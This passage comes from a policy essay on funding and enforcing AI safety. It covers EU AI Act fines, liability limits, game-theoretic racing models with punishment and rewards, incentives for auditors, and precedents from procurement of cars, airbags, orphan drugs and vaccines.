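The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties are broader than most of the American purchase conditions because they apply to the model itself.

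Because fines are limited to 3% of annual revenue, a company can be fined $700 million only if its annual revenue is more than $23 billion. The leading developers now exceed that, but their safety work also costs more. Suppose again that a company with Anthropic's $68 billion in annual revenue faces ten times the costs and ten times the damage in the worked example. The full requirement would then cost it a net $1.4 billion, and the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission would have to catch at least 69% of violations for the expected fine to match the cost of complying. It would have to catch only 18% for the weaker requirement in the second row of the table, which achieves 70% of the reduction in expected harm.

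In the racing version of the example, where every dollar of safety work costs another dollar in delay, full compliance costs this company $4.1 billion. The maximum fine wouldn't be enough to make compliance the cheaper choice, even if the Commission caught every violation.

The limit is also lower than it looks for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's revenue. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the largest possible fine is 1% of its current revenue. A well-funded developer with hardly any revenue can be fined at most €15 million, however dangerous its model is.

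There is little enforcement to judge so far. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine model providers until August 2, 2026, and models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. No fine against a model provider appears to be public. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and a company racing its competitors may fear that delay more than a fine worth 11 days of revenue.

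### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability doesn't require an audit in advance. If courts made the developer in the example pay for all $50 billion of harm, it would choose to spend $391 million on safety, and no official would need to know how much safety costs or how likely an accident is.

Liability works only if the company can pay. Suppose the most it can lose, including its business and all its assets, is $10 billion. It then spends $230 million on safety and leaves a 1% risk of an accident. It would spend the same amount if an accident could do $1 trillion of harm, because victims or taxpayers would bear any damages above $10 billion. The best level of spending for society would be $691 million in that case. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Liability therefore leaves safety spending furthest below the best level for the largest accidents, which are the ones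 that most worry governments.

A rich company may be in much the same position if victims can't prove their case. They usually have to show that the developer caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal used its model or if several models could have produced the same result. If victims of a $50 billion accident have a 20% chance of winning, the expected damages are $10 billion, and the developer again spends $230 million. Courts could multiply damages by five to make up for the cases that victims lose, but the developer would then need $250 billion to pay a successful claim.

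Racing weakens liability further. A developer that thinks it has a 50% chance of going out of business anyway, because a rival may win the market, has half as much to lose in an accident. If its own loss would otherwise be $5 billion, it spends $92 million on safety instead of $161 million.

A fine for missing a safety requirement avoids some of these problems because it can be far smaller than the harm. A company with $5 billion could pay the $700 million fine in the example, but not for a $50 billion accident. But if auditors caught fewer than 2.8% of violations, the necessary fine would also exceed the company's $5 billion.

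Compulsory insurance could help too. An insurer that has to cover $50 billion of harm has a reason to charge careless developers more, so carelessness costs them money before anything goes wrong. However, the insurer must be able to tell careful developers from careless ones, and it can't cover losses large enough to bankrupt both it and the developer.

### Punishment and reward among rivals

The calculations so far assume that more safety is worth having. In the evolutionary model of Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, a penalty can also make developers too cautious. Two developers race for a prize in rounds. A safe developer moves one step per round, and an unsafe developer moves s steps, where s is more than 1. When an unsafe developer wins or ties, it suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has earned.

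Suppose s is 1.5 and the prize is worth 100 points for each round that a safe race takes. Two safe developers average 50 points a round each. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so they average 75 points a round each before allowing for disasters. The table leaves out the small cost of safety and developers' sales during the race because the prize is much larger.

| Choice | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe | Average |
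|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Unsafe, p = 10% | 135 | 67.5 | 101 |
| Unsafe, p = 60% | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Unsafe, p = 90% | 15 | 7.5 | 11 |

Developers in this model tend to copy others who have done better rather than calculate their best move, so the choice with the higher average payoff spreads over time. When p is 60%, unsafe development spreads even though two unsafe developers earn 30 points each and two safe ones would earn 50.

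The general rule follows from the same comparison. Two developers do better if both are safe when (1 − p)·s is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe development spreads by itself only when its average is higher, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, private and social interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any incentive. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and developers as a group are better off as a result.

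Han and colleagues then add developers who punish. These developers always act safely, and they slow down any opponent that acted unsafely in the previous round, which also somewhat slows their own progress. The incentives come from other developers, not from a government. For example, a developer might report a rival's misconduct to the press or refuse to collaborate with the rival.

Punishment can work even when it hurts both sides equally. If the punisher and the unsafe developer each lose at least 1.5 steps a round, neither makes progress, so neither wins. Unsafe developers can then win only against each other, while punishers still earn 50 points against other punishers. Punishers therefore beat unsafe developers whenever p is above 33%, so punishment restores safety across the whole range where it is needed.

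Punishment can backfire when it slows the unsafe developer a lot and the punisher only a little. If the punisher gives up a tenth of a step and the unsafe developer loses a whole one, the punisher moves at 0.9 and its opponent at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishment then spreads even when p is only 10%, and developers earn 50 points each instead of the 67.5 they could have had. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

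A developer can also reward safe rivals by helping them move faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or lending staff. This is much harder to sustain, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that helps in return. Rewards work better than punishment only when they slow the giver a lot and speed up the receiver much more. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, a reward sets the giver back 1.5 steps and moves the receiver forward 3. Two developers that reward each other then advance 2.5 steps a round, and they can displace unsafe developers whenever p is above 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers that offer no rewards.

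In this model, unsafe development is the better result when the risk is low. Rewards do not prevent it, because developers that give them soon lose out to ones that don't, and those lose out to unsafe developers. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medicines.

This advice depends heavily on whose losses are counted. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the lower limit of 33% ignores harm to everyone else. If outsiders lost nine times as much as the developer, safe development would be better for society at any risk above 3.3%, and over-regulation would be possible only below that level. The model therefore gives much less reason to prefer rewards when the danger falls mostly on the public.

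The extra speed from rewards may also be a disadvantage. Safe developers in this model never cause a disaster, so moving at 2.5 steps a round does no harm. But in Gan's model of three AI companies, moving faster is itself dangerous because it gives safety research less time to catch up.

Unlike a rival developer, a government can fund rewards from taxes, which removes the temptation to accept help without returning it. It also loses no ground in the race when it punishes someone, so its penalties resemble those that work well and barely slow the punisher. But the type of penalty matters. Han and colleagues find that their results hardly change if unsafe developers sometimes get caught and lose everything they earned in that round, because the prize for winning is so large that only a loss of speed makes much difference. This favours orders to delay or withdraw a model over fines that a developer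 can treat as a cost of winning.

### Paying auditors to look

A penalty for missing a requirement depends on somebody finding the violation, and an auditor needs a reason to search hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a version of the same race to study a system in which the government licenses private auditors and requires every AI company to use one.

Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools. An auditor with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one without them never does. The tools cost 1 unit, and the government can offer a payment of 1.2 units. Companies see the auditor's choice before deciding how to behave.

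Paying auditors only for the violations they catch can discourage them from investing in good tools, even though the public gets something for every payment. Suppose companies are safe when a good auditor is watching and unsafe otherwise. The good auditor finds no violations, so it earns nothing and loses the 1 unit it spent on tools, while the careless auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

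Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless it misses a violation. The good auditor then collects 1.2 units for deterring unsafe behaviour, which leaves it 0.2 units ahead. The careless one loses its payment because the company it was supposed to watch was unsafe. In general the payment has to exceed

c / (1 − x²)

where c is the extra cost of being a good auditor and x is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company anyway. The chance appears squared because an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in a race. If x is zero, the payment only has to cover the cost of the tools.

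This assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it finds out only one time in five, a careless auditor keeps its payment 80% of the time, and the payment has to exceed 5 units instead of 1. An AI developer can skip a safety test for years without causing an accident, so missed violations could easily stay hidden. The government would need its own inspectors to check some of the auditors' work, and Bova and colleagues accept that private auditors can't replace those inspectors.

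Paying for vigilance also works poorly where misconduct is routine. If both companies in a race are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a good auditor catches both only 36% of the time, so the payment must be about 2.8 units to cover the auditor's costs, compared with about 1.7 units for a bounty. A government might therefore start with bounties and switch to paying for vigilance once most companies comply.

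Better detection can lead to over-regulation here for the same reason that stronger punishment does. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60% brings companies' behaviour closest to what the model treats as the social interest. They add that governments should put more weight on reducing risk when AI systems could do great harm to outsiders.

### Which company should face the penalty?

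Many rules fall on the business that sells a finished product, not on the developer that trained the model inside it. The GSA contract clause, for example, falls on a small software firm that sells the government a tool that runs on another company's model. Whether such a rule makes the product safer depends on how the developer responds.

In Tsoy's model, the developer decides how much to spend on safety before it negotiates a fee with each business that uses its AI. Each business bears the cost of its own accidents, so it then adds enough safety training to reach the level of safety it wants.

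A fine and a subsidy can have the same effect on safety. Suppose a business spends $1 million on safety training and loses $1 million a year to accidents, and that doubling the training would halve the accidents. The government can either fine the business enough to double the cost of each accident or pay half the cost of the training.

| | No policy | Fine | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | $1.00m | $1.41m | $1.41m |
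| Accident losses before fines | $1.00m | $0.71m | $0.71m |
| Total cost to the business | $2.00m | $2.83m | $1.41m |
| Effect on the public budget | – | +$0.71m | −$0.71m |

The fine and the subsidy each increase training by 41% and reduce accidents by 29%. The fine brings in public money but raises the business's costs, so fewer businesses may adopt AI. The subsidy makes adoption more attractive and costs the public as much as the fine would have raised.

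A compulsory minimum standard, backed by audits, has the same drawback as a fine. It raises safety if it is stricter than what companies would have chosen, but if it is too strict, businesses may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday errors, so the results don't cover the dangers that might justify a smaller AI industry.

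A subsidy has to go to the company that is doing the safety work. If the developer has already made its model so safe that the businesses using it add no safety work of their own, a small subsidy for those businesses' training may change nothing, while a subsidy to the developer still helps. Tsoy suggests that a tax on the industry could pay for part of the developer's subsidy, since the businesses would gain from a safer model but each would rather let the others pay.

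Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer has no effect on safety in this model, because the developer raises its fees. New liability usually increases safety, but it can reduce safety if most of the accident costs cannot be prevented, because the companies then earn less from each sale and have less reason to invest.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

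If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. The developer earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the government then requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist still earns slightly more than it spends, so it stays in the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

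A weaker rule does more damage. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer still gains by stopping work, and safety falls to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule has this effect. In their own example, the two companies renegotiate after the rule of 0.49 takes effect. The developer then continues to do half the work but takes 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit.

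Tsoy finds no such effect, for two reasons. First, the businesses in Tsoy's model already make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, until the rule forces the specialist to fill the gap. Second, Tsoy's developer negotiates its fees after it has made its AI model safe, so it can charge for the work it saves its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split before the developer does any work, so the developer can't ask for more if it does a better job.

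AI developers usually set prices after building a model, which is closer to Tsoy's account. But customers will pay more for a safer model only if they can tell it is safer. If they can't, the developer may well leave the safety work to whoever has to comply with the rule.

A government can avoid the problem by setting a minimum safety level for both companies. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, it requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1.0. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each had stopped too early because it paid for all of its own safety work but received only half the extra revenue. The rule assures each company that the other will also do more, which neither could count on before.

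The companies gain because customers in this model pay for every improvement in safety. Customers wouldn't pay for a safeguard that protects only other people, so a rule requiring one would leave both companies worse off, and the government would need a penalty large enough to enforce it.

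## How have procurement and research subsidies compared in other industries?

Economists studying other industries have estimated how much private research follows a public purchase, and a few have compared purchases with subsidies. The main studies measure spending on research but not on safety, and their results conflict.

### Research in the hope of a sale

In the 1980s, the Pentagon held design competitions for major weapons contracts. Lichtenberg argued in 1988 that these contracts worked like prizes, because firms spent their own money on research to win them. He estimated that an extra dollar of sales to the government led a firm to spend 9.3 cents more of its own money on research, compared with 1.7 cents for an extra dollar of sales to other customers, according to *Demand-side vs. supply-side technology policies* (Guerzoni and Raiteri, 2015).

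At that rate, a $200 million award like those the Pentagon announced for four AI developers in 2025 would lead to about $18.6 million in private research spending. If 6% of that went to safety, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, safety spending would rise by about $1.1 million. In the worked example, a safety condition on a contract of the same size could add about $71 million. An ordinary purchase rewards whatever research helps to win the next sale, so most of the money goes to research other than safety.

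Lichtenberg's estimate may also be too high. His data covered only the biggest contractors, and the Pentagon let contractors recover part of their own research costs through contract prices. Lichtenberg later calculated that this practice was, in the long run, a much larger subsidy than the 1981 research tax credit. Some of the research he had counted as private may therefore have been publicly funded. *Innovation for hire* (2020) finds that contractors with more federal sales spend more on research, but no more per dollar of federal sales than per dollar of private sales.

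The government can strengthen a firm's incentive to spend its own money on research by linking the research contract to a later order. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many research contracts came with an unwritten understanding that a firm which did well would get the production contract without competing for it. Firms that won research contracts spent more of their own money on scientific research, apparently to improve their chances of winning the larger production contract.

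Belenzon and Cioaca also model when the government should combine the research and production contracts. If the firm doing the research can also make the product, the promise of an order can produce better research at a lower total cost. They find that the effect on private research has weakened as the government has increasingly awarded research and production separately. This might help explain why Lichtenberg found a premium for government sales in the 1980s and *Innovation for hire* did not. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only listed companies, which can usually afford to invest before an order arrives. Because the promises are unwritten, it is also hard to know how much business each firm expected.

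British grants for AI safety come with no such promise. The Pentagon's AI awards are closer to the arrangement Belenzon and Cioaca describe, since they pay for prototypes and could lead to larger orders. But developers will invest in safety to win those orders only if they expect the Pentagon to choose suppliers partly on safety.

What the government buys also matters. In *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016) tracked federal purchases in each American state over time. In their model, shifting government spending towards high-technology products raises the return on innovation, so firms do more research. Their data supported this prediction after they controlled for fixed differences between states and used instrumental variables to separate cause from coincidence. However, a state's total research is weak evidence of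 which firms responded. If a company moved a laboratory to the state where it had won an order, that state's research would rise without any new research nationally.

Krieger, Prüfer and Strecke find that public procurement can even hinder innovation in Germany, both at individual firms and across the business sector. One plausible reason is that a firm with steady orders for an existing product has less need to develop a new one. This result may be more relevant to GSA's AI agreements than the history of weapons contracts is, because most of those agreements are for products that developers already sell to everyone.

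### Firms that receive several kinds of support

Aschhoff and Sofka's *Innovation on demand?* (2009) compared procurement, research subsidies, regulation and university research, using a 2003 survey of about 1,100 German firms. It measured success by the share of a firm's sales from products new to the market. Procurement and knowledge from universities increased that share about equally. University knowledge helped all kinds of firms, while procurement most helped smaller firms in economically troubled regions and firms in distribution and technological services.

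Guerzoni and Raiteri point out that firms weren't asked in the survey whether they had sold anything to the government. Aschhoff and Sofka instead counted a firm as a government supplier if it named customers as an important source of innovation and those customers belonged to the public sector's industry codes. Those codes also include private companies, and a public body can give a firm an idea without buying anything from it. The analysis also left out firms that had not innovated, though they would have been useful for comparison.

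Guerzoni and Raiteri are mainly concerned that firms often receive several kinds of support at once. A firm that knows how to apply for a grant probably also knows how to bid for a contract and claim a tax credit. Suppose government contracts lead an extra 10% of the firms that receive them to raise their research spending, and grants have no effect. If half the firms with grants also have contracts, and only a tenth of the other firms do, the share of firms that raise their spending will be four percentage points higher among those with grants. Researchers who ignore the contracts will attribute that difference to the grants.

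They tested this using a 2009 survey of managers at 5,238 firms in 29 European countries. They compared firms that received support with similar firms that didn't, matching them by size, industry, country, age, markets and whether they did their own research. The table shows the share of supported firms that increased their spending on innovation, minus the share of similar unsupported firms that did.

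| Public support | Ignoring other support | Firms with only this support |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 7.8 points | No statistically significant difference |
| Tax credit | 10 points | A little over half as much, with weak evidence |
| Contract that allowed the firm to sell an innovation | 11.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Subsidy and contract | – | 22 points |
| All three | – | 30 points |

Guerzoni and Raiteri found that subsidies no longer looked effective once they separated out the firms that also had procurement contracts or tax credits, while the contracts kept most of their effect. The subsidy finding casts doubt on the favourable results of earlier grant studies that didn't check for other support.

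The survey asked only whether changes in public support had helped a firm to innovate, so firms whose subsidies had achieved nothing counted as unsubsidised. This should have made subsidies look more effective than they were, which makes their poor result more convincing. The result for contracts is less secure. A firm almost always has to spend money on an innovation before it can sell it to the government, so some firms may have won contracts because they were already spending more. The survey also recorded only whether spending had gone up, not by how much. Firms that won all three kinds of support may simply have been better run.

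Czarnitzki and Prüfer (2024), in *The Interplay Between Public Procurement of Innovation and R&D Grants*, examined about a decade of data on Belgian firms that already did research. Procurement and grants each raised a firm's research investment, but they worked less well together. By contrast, Guerzoni and Raiteri had earlier found that the two tools reinforced each other.

Both results could be right, because one study counts the firms that increased their spending and the other measures how much firms invest. It also matters whether one tool would have been enough by itself. In the worked example, a government offers a 25% tax credit on all safety spending, a contract that requires $391 million of safety spending, or both. The table shows how much the developer adds to its usual $161 million in each case.

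| Policy | If the contract brings $100m in profit | If the contract brings $150m in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit alone | $29m | $29m |
| Contract alone | $0 | $230m |
| Both | $230m | $230m |

Without the credit, the developer needs $140 million in profit to accept the requirement. The credit covers part of the cost of compliance, which lowers that figure to about $86 million. A contract that brings in $100 million in profit is then enough, so the two tools together achieve far more than the sum of their separate effects. If the contract brings in $150 million, the developer would have complied without the credit, and the $98 million the government pays in tax credits buys no additional compliance.

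Procurement and research subsidies overlap for AI developers too, since ordinary research tax breaks are open to all of them, including those that sell to the government.

### Who chooses the topic

A government that pays for research also has to decide how precisely to describe what it wants. The best evidence on this comes from the US Air Force's awards to small firms. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* quotes a typical request from a conventional competition: "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018, the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology.

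*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won Air Force awards with firms that narrowly missed them, as Howell had done with energy grants. Open awards led to more patents, military sales and venture capital. Conventional awards had none of these effects, but they raised a firm's chance of winning more small-business research awards from the military. Some firms may therefore have come to rely on awards without producing anything the Air Force adopted.

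Open competitions attracted different firms, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself helped too. In the 2021 version of the study, they report that conventional awards also led to more innovation when the topic was less specific. The results apply most directly to firms near the cut-off, which may differ from the strongest applicants. Both types of award pay for research in advance, so comparing them shows the effect of letting firms choose the topic, not the effect of using a purchase instead of a subsidy.

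There is also a theoretical argument for specifying the topic. De Chiara and Iossa (2019) model a public authority that can either name the type of project it will pay for or accept any type. The authority can check the projects that firms submit, but it doesn't know what else they could have offered. Naming the type encourages firms to submit projects they would otherwise have kept back.

Suppose an AI company has two safety projects. One would make its chatbot's answers more reliable, which is worth $10 million to the company and $2 million to everyone else. The other would make its model harder to steal, which is worth $4 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else. The company will submit the first if the government accepts any safety project, but has to submit the second if the government will pay only for protection against theft. Under that narrower rule, however, a company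 whose best idea is a new way to detect deception will submit nothing.

The Air Force had less need to steer firms than an agency that pays for AI safety, because it could use many products that also sold well commercially. An AI safety agency often wants work that no customer will buy, so a completely open call may bring in proposals that mainly help the companies submitting them. The agency could instead specify the problem and let researchers choose the method, which is consistent with the Air Force's better results from less specific topics. Officials could also ask suppliers what is possible before writing a request. *Does market engagement in public procurement foster innovation?* (Berkhout, Rainville and colleagues, 2026) describes such early consultation as comparatively underused in the European Union.

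### Who pays when research fails

Under pull funding, the government pays only for success, so the firm bears the risk of failure and the reward has to exceed the cost of the research. If a project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of success, the reward has to be worth $100 million to the firm. With an 80% chance of success, $12.5 million is enough.

Paying for success doesn't necessarily cost the public more than a grant, since a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 million costs $10 million on average. It also discourages the least promising projects. A firm that privately thinks its chance of success is 2% would accept a $10 million grant, but it wouldn't spend its own $10 million for a 2% chance of $100 million.

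Early research takes a long time and firms don't fully trust promises, so the promised reward has to be larger. If success takes six years, a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year needs a reward of about $177 million. If it also sees a 20% chance that a later government will break the promise, it needs $221 million. A university or start-up that can't raise the first $10 million won't begin the research, however large the reward.

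The US Navy's competitions for small firms deal with this by changing the type of payment as the work advances. According to Microeconomic Insights, the Navy pays for research in the first two phases and invites about 40% of the firms in the first phase into the second. At most one firm then wins a third-phase contract, usually a large order for the product. Few small firms could afford to compete at those odds if they had to pay for all the research themselves.

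Public money for early research may do little to raise companies' own spending. *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (Knott, 2025) describes a 1983 US study by Levy and Terleckyj, which found that each dollar of federal research contracts with industry led companies to spend 27 cents more of their own money. Federal money for universities and private laboratories had a slightly negative effect on company spending that was not statistically significant. The 27 cents is a rough estimate because it comes from national totals.

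This doesn't make university research a poor investment, because cheaper safety methods can reduce a company's risk even if it spends less.

The table arranges the evidence by stage.

| Stage | Who chooses the topic | Who pays for failure | Can the buyer describe the result? | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Mostly the researchers | Mostly the public | Seldom | Open Air Force awards led to military sales and private investment, but conventional ones did not (Howell and colleagues) |
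| Development for a known customer | The buyer sets the goal and the firm designs the product | The public and the firm | Partly | The prospect of a production contract drew in private research (Belenzon and Cioaca) |
| Finished product | The buyer | The firm | Usually | High-technology purchases raised private research (Slavtchev and Wiederhold), but procurement can also hinder innovation (Krieger and colleagues) |

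AI safety work doesn't always mature in clear stages. A buyer can specify how a developer should protect a model against theft, even though attackers keep finding new methods. But nobody can yet write a contract for a model that will never deceive its users, because no test could confirm that the supplier had delivered one. The usual argument for switching from grants to purchases as a technology matures therefore depends on progress in both testing and safety methods.

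### More research and more safety

Most of these studies treat more research or more new products as success. An AI developer that rushed an untested model to market would look more successful by Aschhoff and Sofka's measure, because more of its sales would come from a new product. Patents are also a poor measure of safety, because a developer doesn't get one for delaying a release or employing more people to watch for misuse.

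More private research could make AI more dangerous if most of it went into capability, as in Jensen and colleagues' model when safety can't keep up with performance. A government that copied the Pentagon's design competitions without making safety a criterion might prompt a lot of private research and still increase the risk.

Rivalry also undermines the usual method of comparing firms that receive support with firms that don't. The method works only if supporting one firm has little effect on the others. That is a reasonable assumption for thousands of firms across 29 countries and dozens of industries, but not for a few AI developers that watch one another closely. Suppose a subsidised developer adds $20 million to its safety spending and its only rival cuts its own by $10 million to keep up. Comparing the changes in their spending would show a difference of $30 million, although total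 safety spending rose by only $10 million.

The weapons contractors were most like AI developers, since they competed for a few very large contracts. But the Pentagon ran those competitions and could compare designs before choosing a winner, so a contractor couldn't win just by finishing first. An AI developer can release a model whenever it likes and start winning customers the same day.

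## Where do comparisons with other regulated goods fail?

People who want governments to pay for safer AI often point to products that became safer or cleaner after a government offered money, usually cars, medicines, vaccines and household appliances. They cite secure computers less often, because the American government's attempt to buy them mostly failed.

### Cars for federal employees

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices prescribed by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA had a year to publish its standards. Carmakers then had a year and 90 days to meet them, and got the same notice for every later change. GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965, for cars of the 1967 model year.

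This is the strongest precedent for a purchase condition, because the standards soon applied to everybody's cars. Congress ordered national car standards in 1966, and the new safety agency had little time to write them, so it borrowed heavily from GSA. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that 16 of the 22 original national standards came wholly or partly from GSA's.

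However, many of GSA's standards described things that carmakers already did. Every car on sale had windscreen wipers, for example. The standards also covered steering columns, which could crush the driver's chest in a frontal crash if they were rigid. Manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing columns that absorb the impact, and by the time officials proposed a national standard in December 1966, all General Motors cars and some Chryslers had them. Those were 1967 models, the first that GSA's standards covered, so the purchase condition may have hastened the change, but it didn't start the research.

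GAO estimated in *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976) that cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years had 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents than earlier cars. The purchase condition can't account for all of this reduction, because the 1966 models came before it, the national standards applied from January 1968, and about 30 states had joined Illinois in requiring front seat belts by the 1966 model year.

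Congress had also capped the price of a federal sedan at $1,500 and kept it there for ten years while safety equipment raised costs. Similar cars sold to dealers for more than $1,900. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg, 1968) quotes testimony that GSA sought 3,177 sedans in early 1968 and got a single bid, from American Motors. Walberg opposed the safety rules, but the single bid is a real case of a government offering too little profit to attract suppliers.

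Once every car had to meet national standards, GSA's condition added no further requirements. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged GSA to resume setting advanced standards for its own cars.

### Airbags

In the 1980s the US government used its car purchases to try out driver's airbags, which carmakers had resisted. GSA ordered 5,000 Tempos with the airbags for the 1985 model year from Ford, the only bidder. The national highway safety agency, NHTSA, paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) puts at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million in all. Dole (1985) said in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* that the transport department wanted to protect federal employees, learn how airbags performed in real crashes, and encourage manufacturers and private fleets to adopt them.

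By March 1989, airbags had inflated in 167 crashes involving these cars, some later purchases and a group of converted police cars. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles* (Roberts 1989) reports no severe or critical injuries in those crashes. Two airbags had gone off in parked cars, and engineers changed both designs. The figures are encouraging, but 167 crashes are too few to show how well airbags work. Even if 1.8% of such crashes caused a severe injury, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 167.

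Several insurers bought Tempos with airbags too, and Ford began to offer airbags to the public. In 1988 Chrysler made them standard on six car lines, as Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports. Supporters of the purchase credited it with starting this competition. The purchase did give Ford practice and the government evidence, but the whole industry also faced a deadline. In July 1984, before Ford delivered the first Tempo, Dole had signed an order requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004).

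AI agencies could copy the arrangement for a new safeguard, such as a monitor that stops a model from taking dangerous actions. They could pay for it in a few thousand government accounts and investigate every failure. This method suits faults that occur often enough to study, but agencies would learn little from it about a disaster that might happen once.

### Medicines for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave drug companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases, generally those with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Congress later cut the credit to a quarter of the cost. A company that wins approval also gets the exclusive right to sell that drug for that disease for seven years.

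Arbel calls the Orphan Drug Act a blueprint for an AI safety credit and points to the hundreds of orphan drugs that won approval in the following decades. We can't tell from that number alone how much new research the credit led to. The Act's seven years of market exclusivity may have mattered more, and an old drug counts again when a company wins approval for a rare use. Humira, for example, was already a successful treatment for adult arthritis when it gained orphan approval for a childhood form of the disease in 2008. A company can also try to divide a common disease into several rare ones.

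Even so, the Act seems to have done more than encourage companies to relabel existing drugs. In 2008, the economist Wesley Yin counted new clinical trials instead of approvals and found that the Act led to a lasting increase in trials for the more common rare diseases. The response was weaker for the rarest diseases, where a successful drug has few buyers. A new use for an old drug may also require a real trial, as it did for children with arthritis.

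The weak response for the rarest diseases suggests that a credit could also do little for AI safety, because much safety work has no buyers. Suppose a drug trial costs $100 million and the company expects the drug to earn $60 million in profit before trial costs. A 50% credit turns a $40 million loss into a $10 million gain. If an AI safeguard costs the same but protects only outsiders, the developer might expect to earn nothing from it and would still lose $50 million after the credit.

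Medicines also have a regulator that decides whether a disease is rare enough to qualify, largely by counting patients, and later uses trials to decide whether the drug works. A tax official judging a claim for AI safety research would have no similar count or trial to rely on.

### Vaccines

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, or is in short supply, if it meets stated requirements. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return each received a share of the $1.5 billion on top of that price. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, could collect 15% of the money, or $225 million.

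GSK and Pfizer joined the commitment in 2010, and hundreds of millions of doses followed. But both companies had developed their vaccines before the payments began, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed sales can persuade companies to expand production than that they can persuade them to begin uncertain research.

Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme of 2020, came closer to paying for a new invention. Arbel cites it as an example of the government's purchasing power, but it also funded research. Moderna received public money to develop its vaccine as well as orders for doses. Pfizer took no federal development money and accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Both vaccines reached patients within a year. It is hard to say how much the programme sped this up, because a pandemic was under way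 and governments around the world were bidding for doses.

The buyers of pneumococcal and Covid vaccines could describe what they wanted. A pneumococcal vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains causing severe disease in its target region. Researchers tested Covid vaccines in trials by giving tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and counting who fell ill. Governments also bought nearly all of these vaccines, whereas they buy only a small part of what AI developers sell.

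The closest equivalent in AI is a separate product that protects people from AI, such as software that finds and repairs weaknesses in hospital computers. A government could state how many known weaknesses the software must find, hire hackers to test the repairs and promise to buy the software for every public hospital. Making the model itself safe is different, because a developer can't deliver safety as a batch of identical doses.

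### Appliances

The US government introduced the Energy Star label in 1992 to show which electrical products used less power. The next year, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that qualified. Congress later offered tax credits for efficient appliances and home improvements.

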